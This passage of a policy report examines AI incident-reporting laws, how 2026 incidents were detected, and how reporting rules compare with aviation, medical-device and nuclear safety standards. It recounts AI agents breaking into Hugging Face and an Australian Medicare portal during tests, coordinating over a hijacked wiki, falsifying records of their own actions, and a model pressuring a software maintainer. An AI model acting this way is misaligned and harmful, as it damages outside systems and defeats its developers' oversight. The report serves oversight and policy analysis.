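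All these deadlines start only when the developer learns of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring could discover the break-in months later and still report on time. Hoefer cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, which the company did not detect until late September.

### Federal proposals

Congress has not yet passed a law on reporting AI incidents. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Developers of designated models would have seven days to report to the Department of Commerce, which would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* explains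 that a developer would have to report a model that resisted shutdown or could help attack critical infrastructure, even if it had harmed nobody. A company that finds its model has crossed a threshold in its own framework could therefore have to report that finding.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran introduced with Representative Ted Lieu on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, is narrower. Companies would report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a system to slow down or stop. The bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes events during structured testing and applies only to systems offered to third parties. The bill was still in committee in late November.

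The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require incident reports as part of a wider set of safety rules. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a vote in December. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new incident reporting duties. According to Trahan's summary of a revised version, dated 19 November, the revised bill would keep state laws that give more protection, but its text had not appeared a week later.

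All three bills will lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so the sponsors may find it easier to start again. California and New York can each accept compliance with federal reporting rules that are at least roughly as strict as their own, although New York would still require a copy of every report.

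The White House has moved faster than Congress. In October its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said developers must disclose incidents immediately. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a disclosure process.

### The argument over breadth

The Forum favours a narrow duty to report. It warns that broad definitions would produce so many reports that officials would overlook the important ones, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. It would leave near misses mainly to voluntary sharing. It also thinks companies will share less with one another if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, so they have a reason to prefer a narrow duty, but the problems it describes are real.

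GovAI recommends extending reporting to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports. Hoefer supports the idea and argues that near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, which a single accident does not. The October guidance includes voluntary channels for reporting both accidents and near misses to the government.

The statistical case for near misses is strong. Suppose severe incidents happen on average once every five years, and a change in how companies build AI agents doubles that rate. The chance of at least one severe incident in a given year would rise from

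1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 18% to 1 − e^(−0.4) ≈ 33%

Suppose the rate of severe incidents doubled from one every five years to two every five years. A year without one would still be more likely than not, so officials could not tell that anything had changed. But if there are 100 near misses for every severe incident, the yearly count of near misses would rise from about 20 to about 40. Chance alone usually moves a count of 20 by four or five, so the doubling would stand out within a year.

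Counts of near misses can help an authority estimate the risk of a disaster only if near misses and disasters have similar causes, and if companies report consistently. If the count rose from 20 to 40, the risk might have grown, or companies might have improved their monitoring or become more honest. An authority would need to know how much each company monitors, as well as how many near misses it finds.

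The Forum's concern about volume is plausible, but the volume depends on what companies send. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents raised about 200 moderate alerts a month. If six companies each forwarded that many, an authority would receive about 1,200 a month. Reading them at two hours each would take about 15 full-time staff. A government could afford this, though it would be a poor use of experts. If companies first removed false alarms and grouped repeated faults, far fewer people could do the work.

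The Forum also worries about deadlines that require a company to have finished its analysis. The three existing regimes mostly avoid this. California and New York require little more than the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies, and the EU lets a company record what it doesn't yet know.

The fear that sharing will create legal duties is better founded in New York. If another developer told Heron's developer about an attack that worked on both companies' models, the message might help establish a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. Lawyers might therefore advise the company not to ask for such messages. A rule that information received through a sharing scheme doesn't by itself start the reporting period would help, provided the company still had to investigate promptly.

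However, voluntary sharing is a poor substitute for reporting near misses. The Forum's current agreement does not include governments. Its three categories, which concern weaknesses, attackers and abilities, don't clearly cover failures of a company's own procedures, such as restarting a test after a warning, though other developers could learn from those too. Both states do require large developers to send confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A near miss might appear in a summary, but only if the company had included it in an assessment.

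There is almost no public evidence on how many reports authorities receive, so nobody can yet show whether officials get more reports than they can handle or too few. California's portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, accepts reports from developers and the public but gives no count. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual summary as due on 1 January 2027, with none filed so far. New York has not begun collecting reports, and the European Commission does not appear to have published a total.

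The Hugging Face attack is still evidence that a narrow definition can miss important events. It was among the most serious known failures of control over an AI model, and California's law arguably did not require OpenAI to report it. A low count in the state's first summary would therefore be a poor measure of how often developers lost control of their models in 2026.

Separate reporting schedules for emergencies and near misses would address most of the concerns on both sides. Companies would report actual harm and serious losses of control within days, and near misses every three months in a standard format. Officials could then deal with emergencies first and study the rest for patterns. Companies would also need some assurance that their honest account of a near miss would not become the main evidence against them in court. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill before Congress, applies a similar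 idea to investigations. It would create a board to examine major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on the board's findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Such protection should not extend to the underlying facts, or a company could escape responsibility for serious negligence by being the first to report it.

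## How the AI incidents of 2026 were detected and reported

Reporting deadlines run from when a company learns of an incident, and in 2026 AI companies often learned of incidents late. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible for the year's best-known attack only after another company had detected it. Anthropic found several of its incidents only by searching old records.

### The attack on Hugging Face

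Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. On 16 July the company announced that it had been attacked by an autonomous AI agent and had told law enforcement, but it did not know who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

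On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, which staff did not at first connect with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and warned the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had seen an OpenAI address in their records. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same event, and OpenAI disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

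OpenAI therefore took nine days from the first breach to discover its role, and one more day to disclose it. The disclosure came about eight weeks after the first internal warning, in late May. The slow discovery let agents continue operating until 19 July inside OpenAI's own network, where they were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found another version still in use.

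In its first statement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity "internally". This was true of the activity in OpenAI's own network, but readers could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face. They also couldn't work out the delay, because Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack by 24 July. OpenAI published a full timeline on 26 August.

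In July OpenAI thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions, but outside investigators later found that the agents could already produce the answers. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved the agents' results.

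Hugging Face also revised its account. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a post on a personal blog, the company published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and later corrected the length of the attack and the description of the datasets. A first report should be early and short, since much of it may be wrong, but someone then has to publish the corrections.

### What outside investigators could establish

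OpenAI brought in three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, who spent six days at the company. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day that OpenAI published its report. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

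OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied fuller records, eventually including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

There was so much material that the investigators had to rely on AI to read most of it. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that the AI readers were often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning and were "very credulous" (The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. The finding that hundreds of agents took part is fairly safe because it draws on tens of thousands of messages, but claims about why a particular agent joined are less certain.

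OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the work. METR stated that, apart from redactions marked in the text, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. It also admitted that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but an investigator without that worry might have written a harsher report.

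The most important limit of METR's inquiry was that it did not examine OpenAI's response to the earlier warnings, internal investigation or planned fixes. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argued in KTVU's *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* that people had chosen to switch off the safeguards, and that talk of an AI acting on its own draws attention away from the company. METR couldn't settle that argument because it studied the agents and left out most of the human decisions.

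About a week after the disclosure, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, these investigations would trace misbehaviour back to its origins in training. In this case, only OpenAI traced the misbehaviour in this way. It found that agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings for shortcuts and had sometimes earned rewards for it.

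### The replay and a real test

OpenAI also checked whether its newer monitoring, which examines a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have caught the agents. It concluded that the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, so by about 10 July rather than 19 July (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). In July, OpenAI was already using monitors of this kind on many training runs, but not on these evaluations. Extending them to the evaluations might have been enough.

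Detecting an incident in a replay is easier than detecting it as it happens, because the company already knows what it is looking for. During its wider review, OpenAI used the findings of its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this type of behaviour. It has not made clear whether the monitor in the replay had also been improved in this way, or how many false alarms that monitor would have raised in an ordinary month. A fairer test would use incidents that played no part in improving the monitor, mixed with many harmless records.

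On 27 June, responders let the test continue even after tracing the alert to the agents' message board. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is meant to prevent a repeat of that decision.

On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access, and the new system's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. This real incident is better evidence than the replay because nobody knew about it in advance. It still can't show how often the monitoring misses something, and the network controls had failed before the alert.

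### Whether the law required a report

California said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The attack caused no known deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage, so the only category in doubt is the one for models that deceive their developer. That category is easy to overlook. For example, a summary of the law by the firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists only the other three.

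METR's findings strengthen the case for that category, because agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions and sometimes succeeded. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not the company's staff. It would have more trouble arguing that the attack revealed no additional risk, because it called the attack a "warning shot" about the possible loss of control over AI. California's conclusion is defensible, but the law's text does not make it certain.

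It is also unclear whether the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to report the attack. The Act's reporting duty begins once a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that led the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, copying some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, and OpenAI had released Sol by the time it disclosed the attack. OpenAI could argue that the Sol agents differed from the product on sale because they ran without the safeguards its customers get.

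Even if Sol brings the attack within the Act, it is debatable whether compromised servers and stolen data amount to serious harm to property. The Code of Practice is clearer about serious cybersecurity breaches. If its five-day reporting limit ran from 20 July, OpenAI's report was due on 25 July. There appears to be no public record of whether OpenAI filed one. At that time, the European Commission could not yet fine OpenAI for not filing.

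A wider reporting duty would hardly have sped up the public disclosure, which came a day after OpenAI discovered its role, but it could have made more difference earlier. If the alert of 27 June had counted as a reportable near miss, a 72-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to report it to officials by 30 June, 11 days before the breach. Even if officials had done nothing with the report, someone at OpenAI would have had to write down what the agents were doing, and the leaders who handled the July outage without knowing about the message board could have read it.

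According to SB 53's legislative findings, reporting is meant to keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". The June alert fits that purpose much better than it fits the law's definition of an incident.

### Two incidents that took months to surface

In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts, using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although its leaders had known about it for weeks, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

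OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission, which would not disclose the filing date, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company met the AI Act's requirement to report "without undue delay". It is also unclear which deadline applied, because the agents apparently stole nothing and caused no measurable harm.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

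The owner of an affected system should be told about an incident even if it did too little harm to be a priority for regulators, because the owner may need to change passwords, check records or look for other intruders. Hugging Face heard from OpenAI on the day the company found its credentials. The Australian government wasn't told until at least two months after the breach.

### When the test causes the incident

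In the weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its old test records in July, and perhaps prompted Meta to run a similar check.

According to Kovacs, an editor at the trade publication SecurityWeek, all of Anthropic's and Meta's incidents involved tests by the same security firm, Irregular. Irregular has since begun publishing reports on the causes. When several developers use one testing firm, a fault in its methods can affect all of them, so the firm should warn every customer as soon as one has an incident.

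The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, caused an incident in July. During an AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI had given the model internet access and turned off its cybersecurity safeguards. AISI later reported that no harm had resulted.

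AISI and Anthropic both investigated, and Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The case also exposes a gap in the state laws, which make the developer responsible for reporting even though it may not know about an incident in someone else's test until the tester discloses it.

### How long each step took

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | Known delay |
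|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of a German wiki | Spring | Outside researchers | Months until OpenAI confirmed it; the date of the EU report is undisclosed |
| Breach of the Medicare portal | June | Unclear | Two to four months until the Australian government knew |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Nine days until OpenAI discovered its role, ten until it told the public |
| Anthropic's first three test intrusions | Before its July search | Anthropic, apparently | Found only in old records; disclosed in the same month |
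| False tip from an Anthropic model to the Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic, apparently | About two to three months until the company noticed |
| AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 | July | Unclear | About three months until the detailed public analyses |
| OpenAI's network breach | 20 September | OpenAI's monitoring | 15 minutes until the alert |

The delays have different causes, and a shorter legal deadline would reduce only some of them. A 72-hour limit could have greatly reduced the delay in the Medicare case if OpenAI knew about the breach well before September. It would not have sped up reporting of the false police tip, because Anthropic didn't know about it, and the main remedy there is better monitoring.

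The comparison probably makes detection look better than it is, since it leaves out incidents nobody has noticed. The 15 minutes in September also don't prove a trend. OpenAI was watching a frontier training run unusually closely after the summer's events, and it may watch its older models and less prominent projects less carefully.

### Nineteen published cases

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The series shows that the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated lapse. It also gives other developers examples of what to look for in their own records, including cases that no law required OpenAI to publish.

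OpenAI's 19 cases do not show how often such events occur. OpenAI selects the cases, and 19 in a million agent tasks would be a much higher rate than 19 in a billion. The concentration of cases in May and June is just as hard to interpret. The models in use then may have behaved worse, the controls introduced in August may have reduced later cases, or staff may have searched those months most thoroughly after the attack.

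Other counts don't establish how many incidents there were. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, documented 44 incidents at several developers, but these included cases of agents faking results as well as escaping from tests. The AI Incident Database, a public register based largely on news reports, has a single entry for the Hugging Face attack, dated 11 July. That attack could also be counted as one incident for each of the 700 agents, or for each outside service they used.

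OpenAI could estimate how many cases it has missed by letting outsiders search the same records without seeing its list. Suppose they found ten cases, of which five were already among the 19. They would have found 5/19, or about 26%, of the known cases. If they found the same share of all cases, the total would be

19 × 10 / 5 = 38

and OpenAI would have missed about half. The true total would probably be higher, because both searches would tend to find the most obvious cases. To turn this into a rate, OpenAI would also have to publish how many tasks its agents ran.

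Representative Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because reporting such incidents was still voluntary.

### New evaluations and new rules

Two of the incidents led directly to new evaluations. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often models try to compromise the systems around them during a hacking exercise. OpenAI found that these attempts could happen more than 100 times less often when the models ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT service. That result supports adding safeguards to internal tests, but some of those safeguards could hide the abilities a hacking test is meant to measure.

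In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI replayed its own incident under different conditions. Claude Mythos 5 attacked no less often when it was told that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear whether their behaviour had improved or they had just recognised the test.

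OpenAI also changed how it trains models to deal with tasks they can't complete, and now gives more reward to models that recognise a broken task and stop. Before the attack, 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among these 198. OpenAI is also writing rules on which kinds of misbehaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

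The incidents' effect on the law is harder to trace. In September OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This closely describes the Hugging Face attack, but it might not cover the German wiki incident, in which the agents apparently took nothing confidential. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have adopted his earlier, broader bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

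Wiener and the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws also called on AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent checks (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)). They presented it as an addition to legislation because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

Newsom signed two more AI bills that month, creating a state framework for independent audits, according to *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a critical commentary from AI Central. The commentary objects that the wider package of proposals from companies and senators dealt with audits and company procedures, while the attack had resulted from a badly contained test. OpenAI's proposal for SB 53 partly addresses this objection because it also calls for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. But a requirement to monitor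 tests does not by itself require a company to report what it finds. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's unfinished tasks.

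## Comparing the three mechanisms with established safety standards

Airlines, medical device makers and nuclear plants were reporting dangerous failures to governments decades before AI companies had to. If older industries already use a version of one of the three mechanisms, AI companies and lawmakers can copy rules that have been tested in real accidents, which they can't do for a new mechanism.

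### The standards behind the claim

Ziosi and colleagues compared frameworks with a small group of texts and found that ISO 31000, its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894 and the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 do not explicitly address incident reporting. Risk management standards also rarely include external evaluation or stress-testing. For evaluation triggers, they give the example of section 6.1 of Guide 51, which explains risk analysis in detail but has no equivalent to Microsoft's use of a quick test to determine whether a deeper one is necessary.

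ISO 14971, the medical device standard, had a smaller part in the comparison. Ziosi and colleagues took from it the rule that a manufacturer can rely on the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically working out how the differences between the two could create hazards. Meta and Anthropic also compare new models with earlier ones, but it was unclear whether they studied the differences this carefully.

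Ziosi and colleagues did not examine management system standards in detail. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), it was the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system, and it has 38 controls under nine objectives.

That omission affects the result, because ISO/IEC 42001 contains a version of each mechanism. Clause 8.2 requires a new risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever significant changes are proposed or occur. Annex A includes a process for staff to report concerns, a way for outsiders to report harm, and a plan for telling users about incidents. Independent bodies can certify that an organisation meets the standard. These provisions are limited, and a company can leave out an Annex A control if it justifies the exclusion. But they existed nearly two years before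 the memo, and the wording about significant changes closely follows the 2013 information security standard ISO/IEC 27001.

### Reporting failures

The rules of older industries are a harder test of whether the three mechanisms are new, because those rules are binding and much more specific. The table shows rules that were in force in September 2023, when Anthropic published the first framework.

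| Rules | Events covered | First deadline | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU aviation, Regulation 376/2014 | Events that pose or could pose a significant safety risk | 72 hours for the employee, then 72 hours for the organisation | Early analysis within 30 days, final analysis normally within three months |
| EU medical devices, Regulation 2017/745 | Incidents that led or might have led to death or serious harm | 2 days for a serious public health threat, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, 15 otherwise | Full report after an incomplete first one |
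| US medical devices, 21 CFR 803 | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause them if repeated | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is necessary | Supplementary reports as facts emerge |
| US nuclear reactors, 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73 | Declared emergencies and a list of lesser events | 1, 4 or 8 hours, depending on the event | Written report within 60 days, with causes and corrective action |
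| US chemical plants, 29 CFR 1910.119 | Incidents that caused or could reasonably have caused a catastrophic release | Company starts its own investigation within 48 hours | Company keeps the findings for five years |

The EU's deadlines for reporting AI incidents include the 2, 10 and 15 days used in its medical device rules, which suggests that lawmakers borrowed them. But a device maker must report an incident that "might have led" to serious harm, whereas the AI Act covers incidents that did lead to it. All five sets of rules in the table cover at least some events that harmed nobody, while California's and New York's AI laws mostly leave such events out.

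Aviation also shows why companies need to share reports of near misses. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew near Washington misread an unclear approach chart and narrowly missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Staff at AI companies have no equivalent. An engineer who restarted a test after a warning can tell their employer or a regulator, but cannot report it to a neutral body in exchange for protection from penalties.

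These rules have no precedent for one kind of AI incident that California's law covers, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A valve can fail and an instrument can give a false reading, but not in order to avoid correction. Investigators in older industries can usually trust that a machine did not tamper with its own records, but METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified some of theirs.

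### Checking again after a change

In June 1974, a temporary pipe failed at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, and the resulting explosion killed 28 people. Workers had installed the pipe in place of a cracked reactor, and nobody had properly checked its design. Accidents like this led to a practice called management of change, which the United States made compulsory in 1992 for plants handling large amounts of dangerous chemicals.

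Under the US rule, a plant needs a written procedure for any change to its chemicals, technology, equipment or operating methods, except a "replacement in kind". Before making the change, staff must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it. They must also update the operating instructions and train the people affected.

Under their frameworks, AI companies generally test again if a change is significant, so someone first has to decide that it is. A chemical plant instead reviews every change except a like-for-like replacement, and significance affects only how long the review takes. If the developer of Heron, the imaginary biology model, followed the chemical rule, it could replace a broken server with an identical one without a review. It would have to review connecting Heron to a DNA design program, as well as adding each of 20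 small new tools, even if none of them looked important alone.

Reviews would be a heavy burden for a company that changes its product every day. Most would have to be short, perhaps a one-page form with a named person responsible, and staff might start filling it in without thinking. Even so, the written record would let an auditor see which changes the company had judged harmless, which is difficult without reviews.

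Standards also have triggers based on new information. Clause 10 of ISO 14971 requires a medical device manufacturer to keep collecting information after it starts selling a device, including information about similar devices and advances in the field. If this reveals an unrecognised hazard or suggests that a risk is no longer acceptable, the manufacturer must return to its risk analysis and decide whether to reassess. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdown controls, similarly requires engineers to analyse the effect of a proposed modification and then return to the earliest stage of the safety work that the modification affects.

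An incident at another developer could therefore trigger a review under ISO 14971's approach, even if Heron had worked perfectly. Anthropic's framework does not require such a review outside its regular reports, while the EU Code of Practice comes closer to requiring one. Neither ISO 14971 nor IEC 61508 sets a deadline for the new analysis, so a developer would still need to add its own.

### Triggers based on growth

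Companies' rules for testing after a fourfold or sixfold rise in effective compute look less like established safety standards. A chemical engineer has a fair idea of what a chosen change will do, but an AI developer that trains a model for longer finds out what the model has learned only afterwards. The developer therefore tracks effective compute and tests the model at intervals.

The closest older practice is probably inspecting aircraft for cracks. Engineers estimate how many flights a crack takes to grow from the smallest size an inspector can find to a size that threatens the aircraft. They commonly divide that period by two or more to set the inspection interval, so that an inspector who misses a crack once has another chance to find it.

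Anthropic's first policy had the same elements, with a sixfold safety buffer and a test after every fourfold rise in effective compute. This guaranteed only one test within the buffer. To guarantee two, the interval *k* would have to satisfy

*k*² ≤ 6, so *k* ≤ √6 ≈ 2.4

By the aviation rule of thumb, Anthropic should have tested after every 2.4-fold rise in effective compute. OpenAI's twofold trigger would have met that standard if OpenAI had used a sixfold buffer, as Anthropic did.

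In one respect, the comparison makes AI evaluation triggers seem better grounded than they are. Engineers have measured how cracks grow in aircraft metals for decades, but nobody has a comparable law for dangerous capabilities, which may arrive suddenly. AI developers are therefore using an old form of trigger to track something new, without the science that would justify a particular interval.

Using a cheap test to decide whether to run an expensive one also predates frontier AI. The US Environmental Protection Agency first screens chemicals for effects on hormones, then uses the results to decide which ones need a second, longer tier of tests. Ziosi and colleagues are right that Guide 51, a general guide, has no equivalent of leading indicators, but the practice is not new to safety testing.

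### How independent an assessor must be

Safety standards have long required independent assessment, though "independent" does not always mean external. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. At level 4, the strictest, a continuously operating function must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. The minimum independence of the assessor rises with the level, as the table shows.

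| Standard or arrangement | Who assesses | Degree of independence |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, level 1 | A person who did not do the work | Can belong to the same department |
| IEC 61508, level 2 | An independent person, or an independent department for novel or complex designs | Can belong to the same company |
| IEC 61508, level 3 | An independent department, or an independent organisation for novel or complex designs | Separate management |
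| IEC 61508, level 4 | An independent organisation | Separate management and resources |
| US chemical plant audit, every three years | At least one person who knows the process | Can be the plant's own staff |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | An outside certification body | Separate company, normally paid by the organisation it certifies |
| US nuclear reactors | Resident inspectors from the regulator | Government employees, based at the plant |
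| Anthropic's yearly procedural review | An outside reviewer | Chosen by Anthropic, with approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust |

The rule about novelty is the most useful part for AI. At levels 2 and 3, IEC 61508 calls for the more independent assessor when a company lacks experience with similar designs, or when the design or technology is unusually new or complex. A frontier model fits that description almost by definition. The newness of the field would therefore be a reason to require outside assessment, and Heron's developer couldn't use it as an argument against one.

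However, a large company can meet even IEC 61508's level 4 independence requirement with an internal unit that has its own management and resources. METR is more independent of Anthropic than such a unit would be, because it belongs to no AI company and accepts no payment from one.

Placing assessors inside a company also has a precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. Its rules require plants to give them office space and access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". METR's arrangement at Anthropic closely resembles this, except that it is voluntary.

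Even the group of standards closest to ISO 31000 contains an exception to the Oxford claim. IEC 31010, the companion standard on risk assessment techniques, calls for "independent review processes" to check a risk analysis, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in their later study. The standard gives little guidance on how to make the reviewer independent. Older practice is least helpful to AI on this point, because separate management does not solve the problem of a developer that chooses the assessor, pays for the work and controls access to the model.

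The remedies that Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues collect from other researchers include a shared fund to pay for audits and a regulator's list of auditors who receive assignments in rotation. Rotation would stop a company from choosing a friendly auditor and keep any one auditor from becoming too close to the company. It would work badly at first because few organisations can do the job, and each new team would need weeks to learn how the company works.

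According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation's processes and leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to contracts, context or the law. An auditor could confirm that Heron's developer has a process for assessing risk, follows it and keeps records, without testing Heron on any questions about pathogens. Certification to the standard is therefore similar to Anthropic's procedural review and can't replace testing the model.

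### What is new and what companies borrowed

The Oxford claim is accurate for the texts it mainly compares, because ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not set out these mechanisms in the form frameworks use. It would be wrong if applied to safety practice in general.

The frameworks most clearly borrow incident reporting, protected channels for staff, reviews after a change and independent assessment from established safety standards. Screening with leading indicators is missing from the general standards, but has precedents in others.

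Only a few features of these mechanisms are new in kind, and they come from the technology. Developers test for dangerous abilities that nobody designed, sometimes during development. They use growth in effective compute to decide when to test, and they have to consider that a model might recognise a test and behave differently. They also give models extra tools before an evaluation to approximate the systems that customers will build, a practice that Ziosi and colleagues had not seen in AI risk management standards.

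The difficulties with reporting and independence are mostly about incentives and have little to do with AI, so companies should need a good reason to depart from the older rules on them. They have more reason to experiment with the timing of capability tests.

### What standards ask for and frameworks often omit

Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation that sets risk criteria should consider how it will define and measure consequences and likelihood, how it will keep those measurements consistent, and how several risks might combine. But frameworks usually give little explanation of why a capability threshold is set where it is. Readers also can't tell whether a "High" rating in biology represents as much risk as a "High" rating in cybersecurity.

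The lack of a stated link between tests and risks is a more serious problem. An expert reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) wrote that the reasoning connecting an evaluation to the risk, with its limitations, "is usually absent". A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) similarly found that many frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to their potential real-world impact.

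Suppose Heron's score on laboratory problems rises from 70% to 80%. Under a framework, this matters if the threshold lies between the two numbers. Under the standards, staff would have to estimate how much the extra ten points change the chance of an epidemic. The change might be very small if most attackers fail because they can't get equipment, or large if the newly solved problems include the step where novices usually give up. The standards' approach takes more work and depends on uncertain estimates, but it shows which further test would be worth running.

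Under the standards, organisations should also practise continual improvement by making their risk management more suitable, adequate and effective over time. In most frameworks, companies commit only to reviewing and updating the document, and an update can weaken a framework as well as improve it. To show improvement, a company would need to measure something over time, such as how many incidents its tests had predicted or how long it took to correct a faulty evaluation. IEC 31010 includes a similar step, in which organisations compare predicted results with actual ones.

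### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation sets a limit of one failure per billion flight hours for each type of catastrophic aircraft failure. Ziosi and colleagues convert this to one in about 114,155 years of continuous flying. European certification guidance explains where the limit came from.

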